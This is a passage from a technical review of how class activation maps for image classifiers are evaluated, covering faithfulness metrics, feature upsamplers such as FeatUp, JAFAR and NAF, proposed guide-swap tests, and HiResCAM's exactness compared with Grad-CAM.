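Let $Y_i$ be the classifier's confidence in a class for image $i$, and $O_i$ its confidence after masking. For $N$ images,

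$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[Y_i<O_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The supplement to *FeatUp* omits the division by $N$ in the first formula, evidently by mistake. If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and rises from 0.50 to 0.55 on another, the drops are 25% and 0%. The average drop is therefore 12.5%, and the average increase is 50% because confidence rose on one of the two images.

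According to the supplement, the researchers keep the pixels with the top 50% of map values and blur the others. The main text describes the opposite. There, the researchers argue that a good map marks the most influential regions, so "censoring these regions will have the largest impact", and they equate this with a lower average drop. But hiding the most influential regions should raise the drop, so the scores make sense only with the procedure in the supplement.

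The mask always keeps the top-ranked half of the image, and the order of the 25,088 pixels within that half doesn't affect the score. A map that singles out a dog's eye scores the same as one that spreads evenly over the dog and some lawn, provided their top halves coincide. If an object fills a tenth of the picture, a coarse map can keep all of it along with much of its surroundings. The experiment is therefore badly suited to showing that finer maps resolve small objects.

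A more basic flaw of average drop and average increase, in their usual form, is that a map can score well on both without explaining anything. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) showed this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left corner. Multiplying an image by this map leaves it almost unchanged. Yet on ResNet-50, Fake-CAM beat every real method on both metrics, with an average drop of 0.38 and an average increase of 47.54, compared with 32.99 and 24.27 for Grad-CAM. Its average increase is near 50% because a trivial change to the image raises the confidence about as often as it lowers it, and the metric counts every rise, however small.

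Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, call this a "fundamental flaw" and propose a third metric, average gain, which measures the size of the rises. In the form that *JAFAR* uses, it divides each rise by the room left for one:

$$\mathrm{AG} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,O_i-Y_i)}{1-Y_i}$$

A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 counts as 10%. On ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, Fake-CAM had a nearly ideal average drop of 0.3 and an average increase of 48.3, but its average gain was only 0.4.

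FeatUp's fixed 50% rule prevents any map from keeping almost the whole image, as Fake-CAM does, so this flaw doesn't invalidate FeatUp's results outright. But average increase still counts a 0.001 rise in confidence the same as a 0.3 rise, and without average gain, the table can't show whether the finer maps produced large or small rises.

Average gain can also favour methods that optimise something close to it. Opti-CAM chooses the channel weights for each image to maximise the masked image's class score. Its average gain on ResNet-50 was 68.8, compared with 17.6 for Grad-CAM. In *Visual interpretability*, Sicre (2023), one of the method's developers, acknowledges that all three metrics match what Opti-CAM optimises, and describes the evaluation of saliency maps as lacking consensus and good practice.

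Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a perfectly located object would make a good map, using the human-drawn boxes around ImageNet objects as saliency maps for VGG-16. The average drop was 67.2 with only the box visible and 44.0 with only the background visible. The two regions differ in size, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason to be wary of judging maps by how well they fit the object. *FeatUp* judges its CAMs this way when it presents them as more accurate because they align better with object boundaries.

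### Which classifier the fine map describes

A standard vision transformer computes its class scores from an extra token. The FeatUp experiment instead attaches a linear classifier to the max-pooled patch features. At best, the experiment's maps explain this added classifier, which may rely on different evidence than the transformer's own classifier.

Max-pooling also breaks the exact link between a CAM and the class score. In the earlier example of four cells, the fur values were 3, 1, 0 and 0, the leaf values 0, 1, 2 and 1, and the weights 2 and −1. Max-pooling keeps only the 3 and the 2, so the score is 2·3 − 1·2 = 4. The top-right cell has a CAM value of 1, but lowering its fur value from 1 to 0 would change the CAM value to −1 and leave the score at 4. The CAM therefore marks the cell as evidence for the class, even though the cell contributed nothing to the score. Upsampling can't fix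 this, because the error is already in the coarse map.

For upsamplers that compute weighted averages, one can work out exactly what the finer map adds. Let $a_{pq}$ be the weight of coarse cell $q$ in the feature for pixel $p$. The weights are the same for every channel and add up to 1 for each pixel. The CAM at pixel $p$ is then

$$\sum_k w_k^c \sum_q a_{pq}F_k(q) = \sum_q a_{pq}\sum_k w_k^c F_k(q) = \sum_q a_{pq}M_c(q)$$

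where $M_c$ is the coarse CAM. Upsampling the features first therefore gives the same picture as stretching the finished coarse CAM with the same weights. All 50,176 values are averages of the original 196, and no pixel can score higher than the highest cell. The weights also don't depend on the class, so a map for "dog" and one for "sofa" spread their values over the pixels in the same way.

This holds for bilinear interpolation, for the joint bilateral variant as the paper defines it, and for JAFAR. The fine map describes the same classifier as the coarse one but contains no further evidence about the class. The implicit variant instead fits new features to several runs of the network, so it may capture information that a single coarse map lacks. It also has the best scores. However, it uses the photograph's colours too, and the paper's numerical comparisons include no version without them,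 so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the network.

Applying an existing classifier to upsampled features also requires that the features keep their meaning. In *AnyUp*, Wimmer, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested this with a linear classifier that labels image regions and was trained only on coarse features. Its regions overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 39.73% on bilinearly stretched features and 40.19% on FeatUp features, but only 4.27% on features from LoftUp, another learned upsampler. *FaCT* (2025) reports that LoftUp features resemble one another even across unrelated images, unless one first subtracts their average over the dataset. We would therefore learn little about the original classifier from a CAM that combined its weights with LoftUp features.

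FeatUp passes this check, and its own tests are consistent with that result. Classifiers trained on coarse features gave better segmentation and depth estimates when applied to the fine ones. This shows that the fine features are compatible with the classifier, but not that the network relied on the details they contain.

*FeatUp* lacks stronger tests of this claim. It reports no randomisation test, no planted cue and no experiment with people who use the maps. It also omits deletion and insertion, which remove or add pixels step by step. The test images exclude every misclassified photograph, so a husky labelled "wolf" because of the snow would be left out, even though the paper gives diagnosing failures as a main reason for making such maps.

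### JAFAR and later upsamplers

*JAFAR* provides the most extensive explanation test among FeatUp's successors. Its upsampler compares each pixel with all the coarse cells and averages their features according to the match. The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16, again on 2,000 correctly classified ImageNet images and from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 cells. They report average gain as well, along with three measures from Poppi and colleagues:

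- Coherency is the correlation between the map of an image and the map of its masked version.
- Complexity is, in JAFAR's version, the percentage of pixels with a value other than zero.
- ADCC combines coherency, complexity and average drop in one score (their harmonic mean, after subtracting the last two from 100%).

| Upsampler | Complexity | Average drop | Average increase | Average gain | ADCC |
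|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiFT | 9.4 | 66.9 | 8.7 | 2.3 | 53.0 |
| JAFAR | 44.1 | 17.4 | 30.9 | 6.5 | 73.3 |
| FeatUp, joint bilateral | 58.2 | 15.3 | 24.0 | 4.3 | 64.3 |
| Bilinear | 59.9 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 3.4 | 61.7 |
| SAPA | 69.6 | 8.5 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 55.4 |

LiFT and SAPA are two other learned upsamplers. SAPA beats JAFAR on average drop and average increase, and FeatUp also beats JAFAR on average drop. JAFAR leads on average gain and ADCC, and the paper concludes from the ADCC result that JAFAR's explanations are "significantly more faithful".

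Unlike FeatUp, JAFAR masks the image by keeping every pixel with a positive map value, so a map that highlights more of the image hides less of it. This brings back the problem with Fake-CAM. Across the ten methods compared, the rank correlation between complexity and average drop is −0.87. SAPA highlights the most pixels and has the lowest drop, while LiFT highlights the fewest and has the highest.

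ADCC corrects for this by penalising complexity. JAFAR scores 11.6 points higher than bilinear interpolation, but if its map had the same complexity as the bilinear one and its other values stayed the same, its ADCC would be 62.5 and its lead less than one point. This lead therefore mostly reflects a smaller highlighted area, which one can measure without running the network. High coherency isn't reliable evidence of faithfulness either, since a method that highlighted the same spot on every image would score 100%.

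The separate columns support JAFAR better. Its maps highlight 44% of the pixels and lose 17.4% of the confidence, while bilinear maps highlight 60% and lose 19.0%. JAFAR also has the highest average gain. These results are evidence that the finer map captures useful regions with fewer pixels. But JAFAR only redistributes the coarse map, so the results may simply mean that useful regions tend to end at visible edges. The paper reports no randomisation test, deletion or insertion test, or planted cue that could show whether the network relies on the finer detail.

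The rankings also depend on the set-up. In FeatUp's experiment, the upsampler CARAFE and bilinear interpolation had the same average drop, 10.24. In JAFAR's experiment, CARAFE had an average drop of 49.9 and bilinear interpolation had one of 19.0. The two experiments used different networks, maps and masks, so neither ranking shows how the methods compare in general.

Later work on upsampling has paid less attention to explanation. The main experiments in *AnyUp* cover segmentation, depth and surface orientation. *FaCT* is about interpretability, but it uses upsampled features to help evaluate an explanation of a different network from the one that produced them. The features come from DINOv2, a general-purpose network, and are used to score how consistent a concept is across images.

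Researchers who study saliency maps have become more cautious. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, warns that a high-resolution map "is not automatically a better explanation". It adds that a CAM improved with SAM, a network that outlines objects, partly reflects what SAM has learned. The same concern applies to LoftUp, whose training uses SAM's outlines. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) include a randomisation test and, because of the flaw, no longer report average drop or average increase.

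The design of AnchorUp, a November 2026 upsampler for segmentation, tracking and depth, would allow a more direct test. AnchorUp starts from a classical interpolation and learns only a correction, which contains outlines, whiskers and fur and is flat over the background. Because a CAM is a weighted sum of features, researchers could split it into an interpolated part and a correction, then apply the randomisation test to the correction alone.

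## The source of the detail that upsamplers add

An upsampler that averages coarse features can make a CAM finer without taking any more information from the network. The coarse CAM supplies the values, and the averaging weights determine where they go. In most current upsamplers, these weights and the edges that make the map look detailed come mainly or entirely from the photograph.

### Two cells and an edge

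The argument requires each fine feature to be a weighted average of coarse ones, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It also requires the class score to be linear in the features, meaning a weighted sum of the channels. Under these conditions, upsampling the features amounts to upsampling the finished CAM, as it does with FeatUp's joint bilateral variant.

Take two neighbouring cells with coarse CAM values $M_L$ (left) and $M_R$ (right). If the left cell has weight $a_p$ at pixel $p$, the right cell has weight $1 - a_p$, and the fine CAM is

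$$M(p) = a_p M_L + (1-a_p) M_R = M_R + a_p\,(M_L - M_R)$$

The difference $M_L - M_R$ comes from the network and its classifier. The weight $a_p$ does not depend on the classifier, and many upsamplers compute it from the photograph alone.

Suppose the left cell has a fur value of 3 and a leaf value of 0, and the right cell has a fur value of 0 and a leaf value of 2. The classifier for "dog" again uses weights of 2 for fur and −1 for leaf, so the coarse CAM values are 6 and −2. Four pixels lie in a row across the cells, two in each, and the dog's ear covers the first three. An upsampler that compares colours might give the left cell a weight of 0.9 at the ear pixels and 0.1 at the last pixel.

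| Pixel | Weight of left cell | Fur | Leaves | CAM for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

Averaging the coarse CAM directly gives the same values: 0.9·6 + 0.1·(−2) = 5.2, and 0.1·6 + 0.9·(−2) = −1.2. The map now has a boundary in the middle of the right-hand cell, which comes only from the guide image's colours. If we keep the features but use a guide image whose colours change after the first pixel, the CAM becomes 5.2, −1.2, −1.2, −1.2. The boundary moves by two pixels, although the network, its features and its classifier have not changed.

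The coarse CAM determines whether the values change between two cells and by how much, while the guide image determines where the change happens. If both cells had a CAM value of 3, every pixel would get 3 whatever the photograph looked like.

Moving the boundary also means that the fine map no longer breaks down the class score exactly, which was the main reason to trust a CAM. With average pooling, the class score is the average of the cell values, here (6 − 2)/2 = 2, but the average of the four pixels is 3.6. When training AnyUp, Wimmer and colleagues penalise fine features that don't match the coarse ones after being scaled back down. This should reduce the discrepancy but doesn't rule it out.

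### What sets the weights

FeatUp's joint bilateral variant meets the first condition because averaging features repeatedly still produces an average of the original features. The small network that measures how alike two pixels look is trained using the features of the network being explained, but after training its only input is the photograph.

NAF goes further and keeps the network's features out of the weights altogether. An image encoder turns each pixel of the photograph into a vector $Q_p$, using the pixel itself, its surroundings and its position. Averaging these vectors over the area of a coarse cell $q$ gives a second vector, $K_q$. The weight of cell $q$ at pixel $p$, and the fine feature that results, are

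$$a_{pq} = \frac{e^{Q_p\cdot K_q/\sqrt d}}{\sum_r e^{Q_p\cdot K_r/\sqrt d}}, \qquad \hat F(p) = \sum_q a_{pq}F(q)$$

Here $Q_p\cdot K_q$ measures how well the two vectors match, $d$ is a scaling constant, and both sums run over the cells near $p$. The exponentials are positive and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1, so NAF meets the first condition exactly.

This design lets a single trained NAF work with many different networks, and *NAF* uses the same architecture to remove noise from photographs. Any two networks with the same grid also get identical weights for the same photograph, including a trained network and a randomised copy of it. A randomisation test could therefore change only the coarse values that those weights combine.

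In AnyUp, the weights depend partly on the network being explained. AnyUp compares every channel of the coarse feature map with 128 small learned patterns, averages the responses over all channels, and combines them with information from the photograph. Wimmer and colleagues also trained a version without the feature-map input. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, a linear classifier's regions overlapped with the correct ones by 61.97% on average with this version, compared with 62.16% for the full method and 59.48% for bilinear interpolation. Colour and position alone therefore provided about 93% of the gain over bilinear interpolation.

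*Upsample Anything* (Seo, Hamilton and Kim, 2025) presents a method that needs no training dataset. (Hamilton is also a lead author of FeatUp.) The method shrinks the photograph to the size of the feature grid and, using only the photograph, searches for the weights that best rebuild the original from the small version. It then applies these weights to the features. Seo and colleagues describe this step as involving "no content generation".

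Another experiment added the detail even later. A linear classifier labelled the coarse cells, and the method upsampled the class probabilities instead of the features. Compared with upsampling the features, this raised the overlap rate on COCO from 61.41% to 63.40% and also raised it on two other datasets, but lowered it from 57.92% to 56.36% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The order matters because probabilities are not linear in the features, and because the two versions train their classifiers differently. When the probabilities are upsampled, the fine detail is added after both the network and the classifier have run, so neither can have used it.

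Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026) report in *PixelUp* that earlier upsamplers leak texture from the photograph around object boundaries. PixelUp therefore bases its averaging weights on features from a second network, a version of DINOv3. It segmented images better than NAF in 20 of 21 comparisons. But a CAM made this way would combine the first network's evidence with the second network's outlines, and a person looking for faults in the first network couldn't tell which network a detail came from.

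| Upsampler | Can weights be negative? | What sets the weights for a given image |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | No | Distance |
| Bicubic interpolation | Yes | Distance |
| FeatUp, joint bilateral | No | Distance and photograph |
| NAF | No | Distance and photograph |
| Upsample Anything | No | Distance and photograph |
| AnyUp | No | Distance, photograph and coarse features |
| PixelUp | No | Distance, photograph and a second network |
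| Guided filter | Yes | Distance and photograph |

In each small window, the guided filter, a classical image-processing method, fits a formula that predicts the features from the guide image's colours. It then applies the formula at every pixel. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the coarse features, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. Bicubic interpolation also uses some negative weights. Both methods fail the first condition because negative weights allow the fine CAM to go above or below all the coarse values nearby. If the class score is linear, upsampling the features with either method still gives the same CAM as upsampling the finished CAM.

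### Running the network again

The implicit variant of FeatUp also draws on the explained network's outputs for shifted, zoomed and flipped copies of the image, so it isn't an average of one coarse map.

*FeatSharp* (Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) gets new outputs from enlarged parts of the image. It cuts the image into tiles, enlarges each to the network's normal input size, and runs the network on every tile. With two-by-two tiles, for example, the stitched results form a map with twice as many cells in each direction. Each tile lacks the context of the others, so features can change abruptly at the borders. In one picture, the upper and lower halves of a person's body get visibly different features because a border runs between them. A transformer block then uses the tiled map to refine the map from FeatUp's joint bilateral upsampler, and this step is not a plain average either.

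Ranzinger and colleagues point out that joint bilateral upsampling can't add anything that the network would detect only at a higher input resolution. The same limit applies to every method that uses a single run of the network. FeatSharp avoids this limit by also running the network on enlarged tiles of the image. That can be a drawback for explanation, because the network may not have relied on the added detail when it made its decision. Suppose a bird in the background is too small for the network to detect in the whole photograph but easy to detect in an enlarged tile. A CAM built from the tiles could highlight the bird, even though it played no part in the original decision.

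Copies shifted by a few pixels are much closer to the original image, so FeatUp's implicit variant is less exposed to this risk. A small shift may still change a class score, however. One could compare the copies' scores with the original's and distrust the fine map where they differ.

### A colour chart with known edges

In *From Tokens to Pixels*, Fromme, Markowski and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of upsampled edges on CARL, a vision transformer for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light instead of just red, green and blue. They recorded a ColorChecker, a chart of 24 coloured patches in a dark frame, once upright and once rotated by about 16 degrees. They measured the patches' outlines directly from the recordings, without a neural network, and located each side to within a pixel.

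Each CARL token covered 50 by 50 camera pixels. For each patch and for the frame, the researchers averaged the tokens that lay almost entirely inside it. A simple classifier then assigned every pixel's upsampled feature to the most similar average. The researchers fitted the classifier only to coarse tokens, so any difference in the results came from the upsampler.

They scored the result in two ways. Boundary IoU measures how well the predicted and true areas overlap within 10 pixels of their outlines, and 100% is a perfect score. The contamination width is the distance into a patch at which the frame's contribution falls below a tenth of the feature. In the table, "RGB" and "hyperspectral" refer to the guide image.

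| Method | Boundary IoU (%) | Contamination width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 13.3 | 38.2 |
| Guided filter | 56.6 | 71.0 |
| AnyUp, RGB | 60.4 | 9.2 |
| AnyUp, hyperspectral | 63.6 | 22.6 |
| Joint bilateral, RGB | 62.8 | 3.8 |
| Joint bilateral, hyperspectral | 67.2 | 3.8 |
| Raw spectra, no network | 63.2 | 3.2 |

With the hyperspectral guide image, joint bilateral upsampling improved the boundaries of all 24 patches, and a third recording gave a similar result. This is good evidence for the localisation claim, at least for flat colours and sharp edges. But the same kind of classifier did almost as well without CARL, using only the raw spectrum recorded at each pixel, so the photograph by itself contained enough information to find the edges.

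Fromme and colleagues also varied the token size between 20 and 50 camera pixels. The bilinear result got worse as the tokens grew, but the contamination width for joint bilateral upsampling stayed at about 4 pixels. If the sharpness had come from CARL's grid, it should have declined as the grid became coarser.

A crisp edge can also be misleading when the features away from it are contaminated. In pictures of where the features change, AnyUp's edges looked the narrowest of all, but inside some dark patches, well away from the edge, its features still contained a share of the frame. In a CAM, a pixel there would take part of its value from a neighbouring object, even though the outline between the two looked clean. The guided filter had this problem to a greater degree. It put the edges in roughly the right place but left more contamination than bilinear interpolation did.

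Fromme and colleagues call the chart a favourable case. On images of placentas and mouths, joint bilateral upsampling with the setting chosen on the chart also copied texture, reflections and noise from the guide image. The researchers had no reliable outlines for these images, so they report no scores for them.

### What segmentation scores measure

Papers on upsampling mostly report results on segmentation, in which a classifier labels every pixel. Horikawa and colleagues compared upsamplers on seven networks when they introduced AnchorUp. They retrained each learned upsampler under its published settings, then trained a linear classifier on the upsampled features. The scores are the average overlap between predicted and correct regions on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and on Cityscapes.

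| Upsampler | Pascal VOC (%) | Cityscapes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 77.87 | 56.79 |
| FeatUp, joint bilateral | 77.32 | 56.06 |
| JAFAR | 80.46 | 56.59 |
| AnyUp | 80.66 | 56.82 |
| NAF | 81.06 | 60.61 |
| AnchorUp, bilinear version | 81.06 | 60.77 |

FeatUp scored slightly below bilinear interpolation on both datasets, while NAF scored more than three points above it. Wimmer and colleagues, however, using DINOv2, found FeatUp about 2.5 points better than bilinear interpolation on COCO. Seo and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had trained the classifier too briefly, and extended its training from 10 passes through the data to 100. The gains over bilinear interpolation became modest, and on Cityscapes all six methods for upsampling features, which included bilinear interpolation but not NAF, scored within 0.04 points of one another. Whether FeatUp's finer features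 help locate objects therefore depends on the network and the training.

On Cityscapes, Horikawa and colleagues found that FeatUp, JAFAR and AnyUp beat bilinear interpolation on the three networks trained on images with text, but lost to it on DINOv3, RADIO and a spatial version of Perception Encoder. Training had directly shaped the features of individual cells in the last three networks. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that such features vary coherently from cell to cell, which leaves less for a learned upsampler to improve.

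The most informative result for explanation is that NAF beat FeatUp, JAFAR and AnyUp on both datasets, even though its weights ignore the network's features. Its advantage therefore comes from using the photograph better, not from reading more out of the network. That is legitimate in segmentation, where the aim is to label the image correctly by any means. A CAM is meant to explain the network's prediction, so a better segmentation score doesn't make it a better explanation.

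AnchorUp uses the photograph in the same way. Its bilinear version adds 62% of a NAF-style map to 38% of a bilinear one, so it is also a weighted average. The learned correction is the difference between two averages, so its weights sum to zero and it disappears wherever neighbouring cells match. In a randomisation test of the correction alone, randomising the explained network would change the correction's size and sign, but the photograph would still determine where its edges could appear.

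### Can the guide image restore what the network used?

Even so, one could argue that image-guided upsampling makes the feature map more faithful. The network received the full photograph, and particular pixels caused the features in each cell. If a cell at the edge of a dog has a high fur value, the fur probably caused it rather than the grass in the same cell. Moving that value onto the fur would then restore a location that the coarse grid lost.

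The way some upsamplers learn supports this argument. NAF takes the features that a network computes for a half-size image and learns to reproduce those that the same network computes for the full-size image. Weights that often put features on the wrong side of an edge would do this badly. Since NAF segments images so well, photographs and features evidently share many edges.

But coarse features may also encode where things are within a cell. Wimmer and colleagues say they "almost certainly" do, and cite work that reconstructs images from features. Upsamplers that only average coarse features can't decode this information. They blend the coarse vectors and take the position of the edge from elsewhere, even if the features encode a different position.

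Upsampling with a guide image can also remove detail that the network produced. According to Ranzinger and colleagues, the features of SAM, a network that outlines objects, contain edges inside objects where the photograph has none. Joint bilateral upsampling blurs these edges because the photograph's colour doesn't change there.

The defence is weakest when the network relies on something unexpected, which is when an explanation is most needed. Suppose a classifier relies on a faint mark on a plain wall. The cell containing the mark has a high CAM value, but the image's colours do little to help the upsampler locate the mark within the cell. If the same cell also contains the corner of a picture frame, the upsampler may stop the bright area exactly at the frame. A viewer would see a crisp outline and suspect the frame, which the classifier had ignored, whereas a blurry blob would have shown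 how uncertain the location was.

### A guide-swap test

One could test where the detail comes from by keeping the features and changing the guide image:

1. Run the network on a photograph once and keep its coarse features.
2. Upsample these features with the original photograph, then with an unrelated photograph and with a plain grey image.
3. Compute a CAM from each result and subtract the bilinear CAM, which leaves only the added detail.
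4. Measure how much of this detail stays in place when the guide image changes.

Replacing the guide image with an unrelated photograph would reveal more about AnyUp and JAFAR than about NAF. It is already clear from NAF's formula that a new guide image changes the weights. In AnyUp and JAFAR, the weights also depend on the coarse features, so any detail that stayed in place after the swap would have to come from those features. To run the test on FeatUp's implicit variant, researchers would have to repeat the fitting with the unrelated photograph's colours while keeping the network's original outputs.

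This test is a proposal, as the papers on FeatUp, NAF, AnyUp, AnchorUp, FeatSharp, PixelUp and Upsample Anything don't report one like it. The closest experiment is part of the ColorChecker study. CARL received only light between 400 and 820 nanometres, but the camera also recorded ultraviolet below 400. For the third recording, Fromme and colleagues made a guide image from the ultraviolet bands alone. Joint bilateral upsampling with this guide reached a Boundary IoU of 48.7%, compared with 15.6% for bilinear interpolation and 69.3% with the usual hyperspectral guide image.

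About 60% of the improvement therefore remained when the guide image contained only light that CARL had never received. The ultraviolet bands were blurrier than the others, which may explain much of the loss. With AnyUp, the ultraviolet guide image gave only 33.0%, down from 61.7%. This experiment is weaker than a full guide swap because every guide image showed the same chart, with edges in the same places. It shows that the edges can come from outside the network, but it doesn't test whether they mark what the network used.

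Researchers could test the defence by combining a guide swap with a removal test. They would make one map using the original photograph as the guide and another using the same photograph shifted by half a cell, or 8 pixels for a network with 16-pixel patches. Both maps would have similarly sharp edges, but only the first would have them in the right places. For each of these maps and the bilinear map, researchers would then hide the same small number of top-ranked pixels and compare how far the class score fell.

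If the correctly placed edges produced a larger fall than both the shifted edges and the bilinear map, the photograph would be restoring useful information about the network's evidence. Otherwise, the added detail would have no demonstrated value as an explanation, however well it fitted the objects. A positive result on ordinary photographs would still not settle the case of the mark on the wall, so the test should include networks known to rely on something other than the object.

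## HiResCAM: a guarantee about grid cells and not about pixels

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed to replace Grad-CAM, can make a map more accurate without making its grid finer. It gives one value for each cell of the same coarse feature map that Grad-CAM uses, and it takes no detail from the photograph. It keeps location information that Grad-CAM averages away, and for some networks its values are exactly the amounts that the cells contribute to the class score. The "high resolution" in its name refers to this accuracy, not the number of cells.

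### One gradient for each cell

Both methods start from the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every number $A_{ij}^k$ in the feature map. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel into a single weight $\alpha_k^c$, while HiResCAM multiplies each number by its own gradient:

$$L_{ij}^{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \sum_k \alpha_k^c\, A_{ij}^k, \qquad L_{ij}^{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k$$

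Suppose a 2 by 2 feature map has one channel, which responds to fur, and the final layer has a separate weight for each cell. In the training photographs, fur at the bottom right usually belonged to a rug, so the weight there is negative for the class "dog".

| Cell | Fur value | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
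| Bottom right | 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |

The score is 6 + 1 + 0 − 3 = 4. The average gradient is (3 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM reproduces the fur values. Its brightest cell is the bottom right, even though that cell lowered the score by 3. Setting negative values to zero doesn't help, because averaging has already removed the minus sign. With many channels, Grad-CAM adds up the feature channels, each scaled or inverted as a whole.

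### Why the values are exact

The proof covers networks whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. In such a network, the score for class $c$ is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_{ij}^k\, A_{ij}^k$$

where $w_{ij}^k$ is the weight for channel $k$ at cell $(i,j)$ and $b^c$ is a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to $A_{ij}^k$ is therefore $w_{ij}^k$. Putting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives $\sum_k w_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k$, which is the part of the score that comes from cell $(i,j)$. The cells add up to $y^c - b^c$, and since $b^c$ is the same for every image, it can't explain anything about a particular one. If one set all the features in a cell to zero, the score would fall by exactly that cell's HiResCAM value.

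The proof depends on the score being linear in the features. If the network has two or more fully connected layers with ReLUs between them, or if the map is computed at an earlier, finer layer, the gradient describes only the effect of a small change, and removing a cell's features altogether may change the score by a different amount. Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for these cases, and they knew of no gradient method with a guarantee for every convolutional network.

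HiResCAM has no advantage over Grad-CAM on many popular networks. Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end with global average pooling, which gives every cell in a channel the same weight, $w^k/Z$ for $Z$ cells. The gradients in each channel are therefore already equal, and Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change them. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) compared saliency methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM received the same localisation scores to two decimal places.

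### The PASCAL VOC comparison

Draelos and Carin removed the average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that the two methods would differ. They added a convolutional layer with 512 channels and one fully connected layer, and trained the networks to recognise the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. They then compared the two methods' maps on 1,449 validation images.

They first measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, while Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both with the ResNet. HiResCAM's zeros follow from its definition, because it computes the same breakdown of the score that served as the reference. The experiment does show that Grad-CAM departs from this breakdown in trained networks as well as in constructed examples.

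Grad-CAM nevertheless did slightly better at outlining objects. With the best threshold for each method, class and network, Grad-CAM's average overlap with the marked objects was 31.8% on the ResNet, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet, the scores were 29.4% and 28.9%. Like Mucsányi and colleagues, Draelos and Carin reject such scores as a test of an explanation. Instead, they would use the overlap of a provably correct map to judge the network, and would take a low score as a sign that the network relies on the background or on related objects.

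Forty-two crowd workers also compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class pairs. Five people answered three questions about each pair, which gave 3,750 answers. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and better focused on the object in 18. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM. HiResCAM was more often favoured on focus only for buses and potted plants.

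For these networks, the less faithful map was usually the more plausible one, which can mislead. In one picture, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, whereas HiResCAM also marked other parts of the scene. In chest scans, the less faithful map could instead be the less plausible one. For two lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, whereas HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs. These are selected examples, and the chest-scan maps came from a different network.

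### A network with a disconnected strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested both methods on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They modified VGG-16 so that its last feature map had 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set the weights from the bottom nine rows of cells to the next layer to zero. As a result, the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still learned ImageNet reasonably well: the correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

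The test images showed two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower animal mostly or entirely in the disconnected strip. One hundred images combined pairs of photographs, and another hundred came from an image generator. Each map's score was the norm of its values in the strip (the square root of the sum of their squares) divided by the norm of the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49%. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on the combined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images, which is substantial for a region that could contain no evidence. Six other CAM methods scored between 18.5% and 55.8%.

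HiResCAM scored 0.0% on both sets. The network has several fully connected layers, so the exact breakdown of the score doesn't apply, but a disconnected cell has a gradient of zero in any network.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a small random network with its lower half disconnected. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black, and the lower bound on that value grows with the pixel values beneath the cell. Part of a Grad-CAM map may therefore reflect what is in the photograph, whether or not the network uses it.

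HiResCAM's map had the opposite error. After stretching, it was blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only 24% was disconnected, so it gave no value to 37% of the image that could influence the score. The five connected rows of cells line up with the top 80 rows of pixels, but they respond to pixels as far down as row 170. HiResCAM correctly identified which cells the network used, but stretching its map over the photograph wrongly implied that no pixel in the blank area could influence the score.

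### Receptive fields

A cell's theoretical receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters, after which one cell depends on 7 by 7 pixels. Each of these layers adds one pixel on every side. Strides larger than one make the field grow faster, because neighbouring cells then lie several pixels apart.

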